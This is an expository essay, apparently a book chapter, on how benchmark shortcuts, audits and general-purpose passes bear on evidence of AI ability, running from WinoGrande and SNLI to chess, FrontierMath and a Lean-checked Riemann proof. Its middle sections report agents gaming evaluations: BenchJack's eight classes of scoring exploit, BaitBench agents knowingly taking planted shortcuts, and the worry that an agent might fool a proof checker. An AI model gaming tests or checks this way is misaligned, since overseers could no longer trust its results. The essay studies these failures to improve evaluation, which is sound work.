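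RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the final WinoGrande test, and people scored 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report a score on the unfiltered sentences, but they compared WinoGrande with the original schemas. After training on an older set of student-written puzzles, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the original schemas and 58.9% on WinoGrande.

When RoBERTa trained only on the 9,248 filtered sentences, it did no better than chance. It reached 79.1% after the researchers added back the sentences that the filter had rejected as too predictable, though only to the training set and not to the test. The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% with about 10,000 sentences from the mixed set. So it learned something from the rejected sentences that also worked on the ones the filter had kept. The rejected sentences may have been clear examples of a real skill,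 or a subtler version of the pattern that made them predictable may have survived the filter. Simple word association around the gap doesn't explain the result, since a version of RoBERTa given only the words near the gap scored 50.0%.

### What the filter could not see

AFLite can remove only the patterns that its classifiers can detect. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this matters by filtering SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, using the numbers from three different models. The weakest was an older network called ESIM, and the strongest was RoBERTa.

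| Accuracy on SNLI | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

If the authors had stopped after using ESIM, their test would have looked much harder than the old one but still contained many items that a stronger filter would reject. Even after the strongest filter, a partial-input baseline, a program given only the second sentence, scored 48.5%, while guessing among three equally common labels would get about 33%. The program apparently used clues that the filter had missed.

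People's scores also fell, by about 10 points, so the filter had removed some items that were simply easy. RoBERTa's 30-point fall therefore overstates how much it had relied on artefacts. The filter also selected items that were hard for RoBERTa in particular, although other models' scores fell by at least as much.

The filter also damaged WinoGrande by judging sentences one at a time, so it often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the sentences have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues report slightly more than half. The proof that the original schemas resist rules that ignore the special word depends on having both twins, so the filter weakened this protection while removing another kind of shortcut. Kocijan and colleagues also object that many of the sentences are not true Winograd schemas, and that a later system, UNICORN, scored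 91.2% on WinoGrande despite little progress in commonsense reasoning.

### Automated attacks on tests of agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. A test of agents includes a working environment and marking software as well as questions, so a filter that examines only the questions can't find flaws in the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for scoring exploits in such tests. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and marks its tasks, then checks the benchmark against a list of known kinds of flaw, and finally tries to build a working attack.

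The attack must get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It has to go through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions available to a model taking the test. This makes a false alarm easy to recognise, because an attack that doesn't raise the score has failed.

Wang and colleagues drew up their list from past incidents. It has eight classes of flaw:

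- poor separation between the agent and the marking software;
- answers that the agent can reach;
- marking software that runs code the agent supplied;
- AI judges that text in an answer can sway;
- answer matching that is too loose;
- gaps in the marking logic;
- reliance on results that the agent could have altered;
- permissions that the agent doesn't need.

BenchJack examined ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing and other computer work. It reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how badly a benchmark is compromised, because most flaws affected either one task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score.

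How much a search finds also depends on how long people keep searching. A month before the BenchJack paper, Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported on the same group's earlier audit, which had scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. BenchJack came close to a perfect score on nine benchmarks, including OSWorld.

The researchers then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. KataGo had shown a similar pattern, since training it against one attack left it open to the next. A benchmark author who tests a repair only against the attack that prompted it will overestimate how well it works.

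Those four benchmarks had sounder designs, with better separation between the agent and the marking software. The researchers ran up to three rounds of attack and repair, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing. Wang and colleagues say the other designs would need rebuilding, because small repairs can't separate an agent from marking software that runs in the same place.

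A result of zero means that one auditor, using one list, stopped finding attacks. It is not evidence about dataset artefacts or task-specific methods, which BenchJack doesn't look for. An auditor with a different approach might find more exploits. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit of a coding benchmark that had accepted 42 solutions. One stage compared the instructions with the official checks and refuted 11 of them. A second stage examined how a sample of the solutions worked and refuted 13 more, by finding defects that could not be seen from the instructions and checks alone.

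### From a clue to its use

BenchJack shows that a system can score high without the ability being tested, but not that any ranked system did so. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three levels of evidence on this question. They studied tests of guards, programs that approve or block an agent's actions.

The first level is whether a crude clue predicts the right answers. In one collection of 576 recorded sessions, some honest and some attacks, a randomly chosen attack had shorter commands than a randomly chosen honest session 91% of the time. In another collection, a program memorised whether the use of each tool was mostly safe or unsafe, and its F1 for spotting unsafe steps was 0.901. Its F1 fell to 0.495 on a subject area it had not trained on, because few of the tools were the same.

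The second level is whether a guard's decisions vary with the clue. Some steps came after text from an outside source, which the test enclosed in a special tag. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked safe steps 74 percentage points more often when the tag was present. This could be a shortcut, but it could also be reasonable caution, since the tag signals that the text may be untrustworthy.

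At the third level, the researchers change only the clue and see whether the decision changes. They made edited copies of 64 steps, half of them safe. One edit reworded the tag but kept its warning, another replaced tool names with meaningless ones, and a control changed only the spacing. Haiku judged every version three times. Rewording the tag lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points, and renaming the tools raised it by 11.5.

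Haiku still blocked all the unsafe steps, so these changes came entirely from the safe half, where they amount to about 17 and 23 points. That is a large effect for edits meant to preserve the meaning, although no independent person checked that they did. The same edits changed the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 0 and 1 point. Both guards had the same clue, but only Haiku's decisions depended much on its exact form. A false-pass rate therefore depends on both the test and the kind of system being tested, and a weakness found in one guard is poor evidence of the same weakness in another.

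### How often agents take the bait

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and count how many systems take it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents three data-analysis tasks. Each agent had to build a program that predicted a number or a label from a table of data, and it could check its score on a public test without limit. The researchers kept a second test hidden and designed each shortcut to work only on the public one.

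- In the first task, the public test contained the same sources of data as the training set, such as the same users or devices, so a program could look up each source's past results.
- In the second, the public test contained near-copies of training items with the same answers.
- In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest program could expect to beat 50%, but an agent could fit its program to the particular public labels.

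Two AI judges decided that the agents had taken the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. The rates for the three tasks were 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%. The last rate would have been higher under a stricter rule, because agents often read the coin-flip labels, but the judges counted this as taking the shortcut only if the final program relied on them.

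A prompt that warned against such methods lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points. Most of the agents usually showed that they had noticed the problem when they exploited it, so in those runs they were not simply making a statistical mistake.

The worked example assumed that a system without the ability would pass half the time if a shortcut existed. The BaitBench rates suggest that this is plausible for agents told to maximise a score, at least when the shortcut is easy to find. The comparison is loose, because an agent may take a shortcut even if it could have done the task honestly. The rates also depend on both finding a shortcut and being willing to use it, since an agent that finds one and leaves it alone counts the same as one that never notices it.

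### Tuning the software around a model

People usually guard against overfitting by testing a system on tasks it has not seen. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of shortcut that this precaution misses. They looked at harnesses, the kind of software that teams wrote around language models for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers now use coding agents to revise a harness repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the benchmark score.

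A harness can become fitted to conventions that all of a benchmark's tasks share. In OfficeQA, a test on US Treasury documents, many questions depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions. The units nearly always appear just before the table. A harness that directs the model there will do well on new questions from the same benchmark, but may fail on documents with a different layout. The pictures of stars and moons had the same problem.

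Zhu and colleagues' method, CHASE, sets two coding agents against each other. One edits the harness to raise the score, while the other tries to remove the improvement by changing how the benchmark presents its tasks. Automatic checks are meant to keep the questions, answers and scoring the same. If the changed presentation has the same effect on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness have to keep their gains under it too.

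To measure the effect directly, the researchers wrote 320 artificial bookkeeping tasks with known shortcuts and a second version without them. They used 208 of the tasks for the final test:

| Harness | With shortcuts | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| Tuned by HarnessEvolve, an earlier method | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Tuned by CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the original harness on the benchmark as released, but only 3.0 on the version without shortcuts, which is within the margin of error. CHASE gained less than HarnessEvolve on the released benchmark and much more on the version without shortcuts. The original harness lost 67 points when the shortcuts were removed, so the model seems to have depended heavily on them before any tuning.

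There is less evidence from real benchmarks. On 21 tasks from the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 percentage points when the researchers changed the formatting of the tasks and the order of some fields. CHASE's gain fell only from 11.4 to 10.5. Each task was attempted five times, so HarnessEvolve went from 9 extra successes out of 105 attempts to 4, and CHASE went from 12 to 11.

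The paper also has a theorem about a failed search. Suppose the second agent finds the permitted change that does the most damage on its own search tasks, but the damage doesn't show up on fresh tasks. Then no permitted change can destroy much more of the gain than a stated limit. The theorem assumes that the agent finds the most damaging change, which no real searcher can guarantee.

The limit is also very loose for small samples. The researchers used 24 fresh questions in each of three rounds on OfficeQA. At 95% confidence, one error term in the formula is about 270 percentage points, which is more than the 200 points by which a gain could possibly shrink. Reducing that term to 10 points would take about 17,500 questions per round. For tests of ordinary size, then, the theorem can't provide a guarantee after a failed search, and we need another way to judge how much evidence the failure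 provides.

### What a failed audit is worth

The probability argument needs an estimate of how likely the searcher was to find a shortcut if there was one. Planted shortcuts can provide that estimate. Suppose the author of a new test makes 20 copies, plants a different shortcut in each, and gives them to an auditor, who finds 16 of the shortcuts. The auditor's estimated chance of finding a shortcut is 80%. The auditor then examines the real test and finds none.

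As in the worked example, suppose that the chance of a shortcut was 0.5 before the audit and that a system has the ability with probability 0.1. An audit that finds no shortcut lowers the chance of one to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.17. A pass then raises the probability of the ability to 0.55, compared with 0.29 without an audit. One such audit of known strength would lower the chance of a shortcut about as much as seven failed independent attempts in the original example, each with a 20% chance of success.

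| Chance that the audit finds an existing shortcut | Probability of a shortcut after a failed audit | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The 80% is uncertain even if the planted shortcuts are realistic. With 16 of 20 found, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 58% to 92%, so the probability that a system has the ability, given that it passes, could be from 0.40 to 0.73. Real trials have often been smaller. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), the auditor found 10 of 12 planted defects, which is compatible with a true rate from 55% to 95%.

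A bigger worry is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an AI auditor on several kinds of material. The auditor caught 23 of 25 scientific results that the study had deliberately falsified. But it caught only 33 of 110 programs that had natural defects and had passed the visible tests, even with eight separate readings of each program. The materials differ too much for a direct comparison, but anyone who had estimated the second rate from the first would have been badly wrong.

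Repeating an audit also helps less than the simple formula suggests. A single reading caught 10.7% of the natural defects. If every reading had the same independent chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught about 60%, but they caught 30%. Some defects are much harder for a given auditor to see, so rereading by the same auditor mostly finds the easy ones again. This effect accounts for the difference between 0.41 and 0.33 in the table.

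Planted flaws are most useful when they are of many kinds, because they can then show which kinds an auditor misses. Dong's AI auditor caught 65 of 140 planted faults (46%) in tables of scientific data. That average hides the fact that it missed every fault of two of the seven kinds. It caught none of the 20 cases of duplicated rows and none of the 20 shuffled columns, since finding these means comparing many rows. A conventional checking program did better on the faults it was written to find, and together the two methods flagged 112 of the 140.

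Another option is to use real flaws that others have already found. Tu, Wang and colleagues (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026) used five language models to audit 50 biology tasks that experts had reviewed independently. Together, the models found 20 of the experts' 24 problems (83%), at a cost of less than $15. Because these flaws occurred naturally, this rate avoids the problem with planted ones. However, it covers only flaws that experts could see. Many of these, such as incorrect official answers, make good answers fail, and finding them is different from finding shortcuts.

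Such trials are easy to get wrong. In *CrossAudit* (2026), researchers planted 43 defects and then accidentally left the answer key where others could read it. A trial also has to include clean material, because an auditor that flags everything will find every planted flaw. Dong's auditor flagged 16% of the correct programs over its eight readings. In the study of falsified results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, but 8 of those 12 had real defects that the researchers had introduced by mistake.

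### How a test wears out

Every search for shortcuts reduces a test's value if people can learn from the results. WinoGrande, for example, published the sentences that its filter had rejected, and training on them raised RoBERTa's score from chance to 79.1%. A list of a benchmark's weaknesses helps people get a high score on the unrepaired version as much as it helps people repair it.

Methods for preventing shortcuts can also produce practice material. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote web-search questions for training models. They had a strong agent try each draft and revised the ones it solved too easily. After a model was fine-tuned on successful searches for such questions, its score on BrowseComp, an established search test, rose from 62.9% to 83.3%. The model may well have become better at searching, but a high BrowseComp score is now harder to interpret because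 developers can produce many practice questions of the same general type.

Repeated scoring makes a test's results less trustworthy even if nobody finds a shortcut. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated programs, all of which only guess, on a yes-or-no test of 100 items. They average 50%, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%. If the team reports only that score, it will seem to have made progress, although the program would average 50% on new items. With 1,000 items the best would score about 53%, so the effect is smaller on larger tests. The ARC contestants received thousands of scores on the same hidden puzzles, which gave them far more opportunity to pick out a lucky result.

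Test designers can limit the damage by using each set of items for only one purpose. Zhu and colleagues used separate tasks for tuning the harness, finding damaging changes, confirming them and making the final measurement, and they kept the last set sealed until the end. They suggest publishing the damaging changes as extra columns in a table of results, so that people can test old and new systems on each one. This makes systems easier to compare, but a developer can then tune a harness to the published changes too, much as Jia and Liang's retrained system learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

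## Does the search record matter when a general-purpose system passes?

Most of the shortcuts described so far came from people working on a single test. Deep Blue's programmers were working on chess, and Sakaguchi's team trained RoBERTa on thousands of pronoun puzzles. If a language model that nobody prepared for pronoun puzzles passes them, and also passes tests of reading, arithmetic and programming, it is unlikely to have a separate trick for each. Breadth might then replace a search record, and a pass by a general-purpose system would be good evidence even on a test nobody had tried to beat. This is the most serious objection to the thesis, and it is partly right.

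### What several passes are worth

The earlier worked example extends to several tests that nobody has searched for shortcuts. As before, a system with the ability passes each test with probability 0.9, and one without it passes with probability 0.25.

If the shortcuts are independent, a system without the ability passes all four tests with probability 0.25^4, or about 0.004, and a system with the ability passes them with probability 0.9^4, or about 0.66. The likelihood ratio is 168, so four passes raise the probability of the ability from 0.1 to 0.95. One pass after ten failed searches raised it only to 0.67.

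Now suppose the tests could all be passed falsely for the same reason. With probability s, the training text contained the answers to all of them, and any system trained on it passes them all. A system then passes all k tests with probability s + (1 − s) × 0.25^k if it lacks the ability and s + (1 − s) × 0.9^k if it has it.

| Tests passed | Probability of the ability, no shared cause | With s = 0.02 | With s = 0.2 |
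|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

With a 20% chance of leaked answers, four passes are worth no more than a single pass without that risk. More tests don't help, because the leak would cover them too. But if a check of the training text would have caught such a leak 92% of the time and found nothing, s, the chance of a leak, falls from 0.2 to about 0.02, and four passes are worth 0.76 instead of 0.28. So passing many tests reduces the need to search each one separately, but makes it more important to search for a single cause, such as a leak, that could explain all the passes.

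Contamination is only one shared cause. A single skill at finding holes in marking software explains all of BenchJack's near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks, even though they look like breadth. Developers can also make a system's ability look broad by choosing which results to publish. In the example without a shared cause, a system that lacks the ability would still pass about ten of the forty tests, and its developer could announce only the best four.

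A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines a weak form of artificial general intelligence as a single system that can pass a Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must be "unified", so a developer cannot meet the conditions with four separate programs "cobbled together". It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem.

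This requirement rules out a collection of separate programs, but a developer could still fine-tune one neural network on all four tasks, and it might then be poor at everything else. The list of tasks is public, which makes this easier. Passing a range of tests is better evidence of general ability when the developer did not know the tests in advance.

### GPT-2 without task training

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 became an early and influential example of a system evaluated on many tests without being trained for any of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it only to predict text from about eight million web pages, which they collected by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had rated well (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

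To test reading comprehension, GPT-2's developers gave it a document and a conversation about the document that ended with a question, and let it continue the text. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article.

| Test | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 273 Winograd schema sentences | 70.7% | 50% for guessing |
| CoQA, questions about a document (F1) | 55 | 89 for people |
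| Summaries of news articles (overlap with a human summary) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences |
| French to English translation (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated examples |
| Factual questions, without looking anything up | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that could search documents |

None of these scores is close to a pass by human standards, and Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 without further training was "still far from use-able". But on CoQA, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 practice questions.

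GPT-2 had not practiced on CoQA's questions, which also removed one kind of shortcut. Programs trained on SNLI had learned from its practice items that a sentence containing "nobody" was usually false. CoQA came out after the last of GPT-2's training pages, so GPT-2 could not have learned the habits of the people who wrote CoQA's questions, and researchers could rule out that shortcut without searching for those habits.

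Other shortcuts work without practice on the benchmark because they rely on patterns in ordinary text. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with some name from the document. It could also have learned from any collection of web pages that people repair roofs more often than trees, which could help it on the Winograd schemas. Trichelair and colleagues' search for sentences solvable by word association therefore still mattered for GPT-2, and Radford and colleagues referred readers to it.

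They also looked for leaked answers by searching the training text for any run of eight words from the tests. Ten schemas matched, but two of the matches were spurious, and only one schema appeared in a context that gave away the answer. For CoQA, they estimated that documents already seen in training had added between 0.5 and 1 point to the score. The search would have missed answers discussed in different words, but its results make copying an unlikely explanation for most of GPT-2's score.

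The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was unimpressed by GPT-2, and in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020) he described trying it on simple situations that weren't from any benchmark. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Rome" by making the speaker fluent in Italian, but it made someone from Mykonos fluent in Creole and someone from Hamburg fluent in English. It got one right out of five smaller places that Marcus tried. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus made himself.

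The smaller places were a good test because a system that knew the rule "people usually speak the language of the place where they grew up" could still get Mykonos wrong if it didn't know where Mykonos is, but it should have got Hamburg and Cleveland right. Marcus concluded that prediction is not understanding and that any appearance of understanding in GPT-2 was an illusion.

Marcus's examples do show that GPT-2 was unreliable, as one would expect of a system that got 29% of the schemas wrong, but they don't show that it had learned nothing general. He also took GPT-2 as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Within months, GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in much the same way on more text, scored 88.3% on the schemas. A system can fail tests of breadth while the method behind it is still improving quickly, much as the ratings of chess programs improved for decades.

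### Weak chess from a general system

Language models have also played the old games. In August 2025 Kaggle, the site that hosted the first ARC contest, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models received the position as text and had no chess program to help them. A model that repeatedly failed to name a legal move lost the game, and several games ended that way after a few moves.

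OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion who commented on the match, rated o3's play at about 1,200 and Grok's at about 800. MacHack-6 had reached about 1,500 in the late 1960s. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 models led Kaggle's chess ratings for language models, and developers have released much stronger models since.

In October 2025 o3 also won the most money among nine language models in a poker game of about 3,800 hands. This is weaker evidence than the chess result. Pluribus's lead over professionals was barely distinguishable from luck even after 10,000 hands, and o3's opponents were other language models.

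These results show much less skill at chess than Deep Blue had, but they may be better evidence of generality. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the rules, so its never making an illegal move is not evidence that it learned anything. A language model has to keep track of the pieces using abilities it acquired from text, and the same network can also write a letter or debug a program. Even a complete legal game by o3 is therefore some evidence of a skill that its developers did not write by hand.

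These models had already seen chess in training. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training text included games between players rated at least 1,800. A model can therefore repeat well-known openings from memory, but not a whole game, because most games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded. Shuffling the pieces on the back row before the first move, as in Chess960, makes most memorised openings useless. If a model plays much worse when the pieces are shuffled, it was probably relying on familiar positions. If it plays about as well, its chess is better evidence of a general ability, whatever its rating.

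### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem in mathematics has no answer key that could leak into the training data. *FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. To put earlier AI results on unsolved problems in context, Epoch AI asked, among other things, how hard people had already tried to solve them. The first problem in the benchmark that AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, they had failed to prove it then and in several attempts since.

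A program can mark an answer when the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that, for these problems, a brute-force search should be infeasible. This is an attempt to rule out one shortcut in advance, much as ARC-AGI-2's makers tried to do.

Contamination is still possible if a problem is listed as open but someone has already solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found solutions in published papers that the list's maintainers had missed. Finding them was useful, but it took a different skill from solving the problems.

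A long record of failure also means something different for an open problem than for Winograd schemas. People could solve the schemas that programs failed, so those failures were about machines. With an open problem, the people who failed had general intelligence. Their failure shows that the problem is hard, but not that a narrow method is less likely to solve it than a broad one.

Suppose a system with a talent for mathematical research would solve a problem with probability 0.01, and a system with only a narrow method would solve it with probability 0.001. The talented system is then ten times as likely to solve it. If another fifty years of human failure lead us to divide both probabilities by ten, the ratio is still ten. The extra failures make a solution more surprising, but they don't help us decide which kind of system found it.

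In this case, an AI system's failure is almost no evidence of whether it is narrow or talented. The narrow system fails with probability 0.999 and the talented one with probability 0.990, a ratio of 1.009. A failure on an ordinary benchmark is informative because capable systems usually pass.

### A record that fell to a known technique

Research on elliptic curves shows that a problem can go unsolved for years despite experts' efforts and then be solved without a new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians are interested in the points on the curve where x and y are both fractions. They can construct more of these points by drawing lines through ones they already have. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the infinite families of points. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how large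 the rank can be.

Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record stood for 18 years. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains how Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. They used the same surface on which Elkies had found the 2006 curve. It is made up of a family of curves, each with at least 17 independent points. Their program picked out promising curves and searched them for further independent points, and it found 12 more on one of them.

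Eighteen years passed without a new record, but for part of that time Elkies, who knew the technique best, was not using it. Quanta Magazine describes how Klagsbrun met him at a conference in 2019, offered computing power and fast code, and persuaded him to return to the search. As with Monte Carlo methods in Go, the number of years is a poor measure of the effort, so the gap is weak evidence that people had exhausted the method.

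Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* set a curve of rank 30 as a test for AI. An answer is a curve and 30 points on it, and a program can check that the points are independent. Because such curves are hard to construct, Epoch hoped that an AI would succeed only through "a useful new idea".

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell posted a curve of rank at least 30 on August 20, 2026, and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Both credit Anthropic's model Claude. They know the field well, but Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was relatively simple. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon.

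Quanta Magazine's November 2026 article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* traces these records to the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Epoch's hope was therefore mistaken in the same way as the old belief that a chess champion must be generally intelligent. The curves are genuine, and finding them took skill in applying a difficult method. But passing a test that accepts any curve of rank 30 doesn't show whether the solver had that skill or originality, and a narrow method had already succeeded twice.

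### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, February 2026) surveyed 165 years of approaches to the problem, none of which had produced a proof.

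In August, somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It could not, but in trying, it combined published results in a new way. Anthropic reports that this raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. As with chess ratings, a record of only passes and fails would not have shown this progress.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and at 17 million lines it is too long for anyone to check by reading. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), as AI models became good at finding software bugs that year, people grew more worried that an AI agent might exploit a flaw in the proof checker instead of proving the theorem. This would be a scoring exploit, though Breitner had not seen an agent try it without being asked.

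The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced the results of four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the library's statement.
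- Several proof checkers had accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code from the original files. Sound benchmarks in the BenchJack study similarly kept the agent separate from the marking software. Together, the checks make a false pass from faulty marking very unlikely.

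The earlier failed attempts to find shortcuts don't show whether the ability belonged to the model or to a person. Chollet objected that the intelligence behind chess programs belonged to the engineer, and a similar objection could apply here because Alpöge is an expert who worked closely with the model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

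On the other hand, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older method had proved a similar statement for certain curves by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to such polynomials, and Claude's idea was to imitate them with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge also admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He can't have supplied the parts he doesn't understand, so the usual explanation for a narrow program's success can explain at most part of this one.

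The proof is strong evidence of an ability to do original mathematics with expert help. It draws on methods from across number theory, so it probably doesn't rest on a single trick. It is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone, and less famous results may be more useful for judging that. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A single prompt leaves much less room for an expert to do the thinking. The results could still be a selection from many attempts, so the total is more informative if OpenAI also reports how many problems its system tried.

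Neither achievement is direct evidence of common sense or of skill at running a business, because a system could be general within mathematics and narrow outside it. The 165-year record doesn't help with that question, because the people in it were trying to prove a theorem, not to find a system that can do only mathematics.

### When failure has two causes

Matrix multiplication has a record of failure that ended unusually clearly. The school method of multiplying two square matrices, which are n-by-n tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method splits larger matrices into quarters again and again, so it needs about n^2.81 operations, where 2.81 is roughly the power to which 2 must be raised to give 7.

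Later improvements brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October 2026 that lowered the exponent to 2.25, and that outside researchers have since proved the result themselves. It also reports that in November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better.

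For decades, people failed to get below 2.37 because they had not found the right method, and they failed to reach 2 because no method for reaching 2 exists. They could not have told from the record of attempts which failure had which cause. A record of failed searches for a shortcut is ambiguous in the same way.

The November proof removed the ambiguity by covering every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of. No search record for a benchmark comes close to that coverage, and it is hard to see how one could, because nobody can define "commonsense reasoning" precisely enough to prove that a test requires it. Like the Riemann proof, the result is evidence of an ability to do original mathematics, but showing how far that ability extends requires other evidence.

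### Is every solved task called narrow afterwards?

Some readers will object that these distinctions are too easy to draw after a machine has passed. Pamela McCorduck complained that critics discount each achievement once a machine has managed it, and her complaint applies to most of the cases in this history. It is most persuasive as an objection to the critics' method rather than as a claim about the machines. If a critic decides after every pass that the test must have been easier than it looked, the claim that machines lack general intelligence has never been tested, because no result could have counted against it. The same critics credit people with understanding after a single conversation, without asking for a record of failed attempts to find a shortcut.

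Douglas Hofstadter, for example, tied chess mastery to general intelligence in 1979. In 1996, after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, he told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He had come to think that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

But language models later led him to raise his opinion of the machines, rather than lower his opinion of the test as he had after the chess match. In 2022 he was still writing in *The Economist* that GPT-3 gave a date when asked about the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. A year later, he told an interviewer that the progress of language models was making some of his core beliefs collapse.

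Both responses can be reasonable, but Bayes' rule limits both. In the worked example, a pass after ten failed searches raised the probability that a shortcut existed from 0.10 to 0.39, and the probability that the system had the ability from 0.10 to 0.67. A critic who becomes more confident in a shortcut because of the pass must also become more confident in the ability, unless there is separate evidence of a shortcut. There was plenty of such evidence for Deep Blue, because its designers had published how it worked.

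Critics can also protect themselves against the charge by deciding what they will count as narrow before a system takes a test. They can name transfer tests, which are different tasks that anything with the target ability should also manage. If Hofstadter had said in 1979 that a champion chess program must also be able to explain checkmate or learn a new board game from its rules, nobody could have accused him of changing the standard when Deep Blue could do neither.

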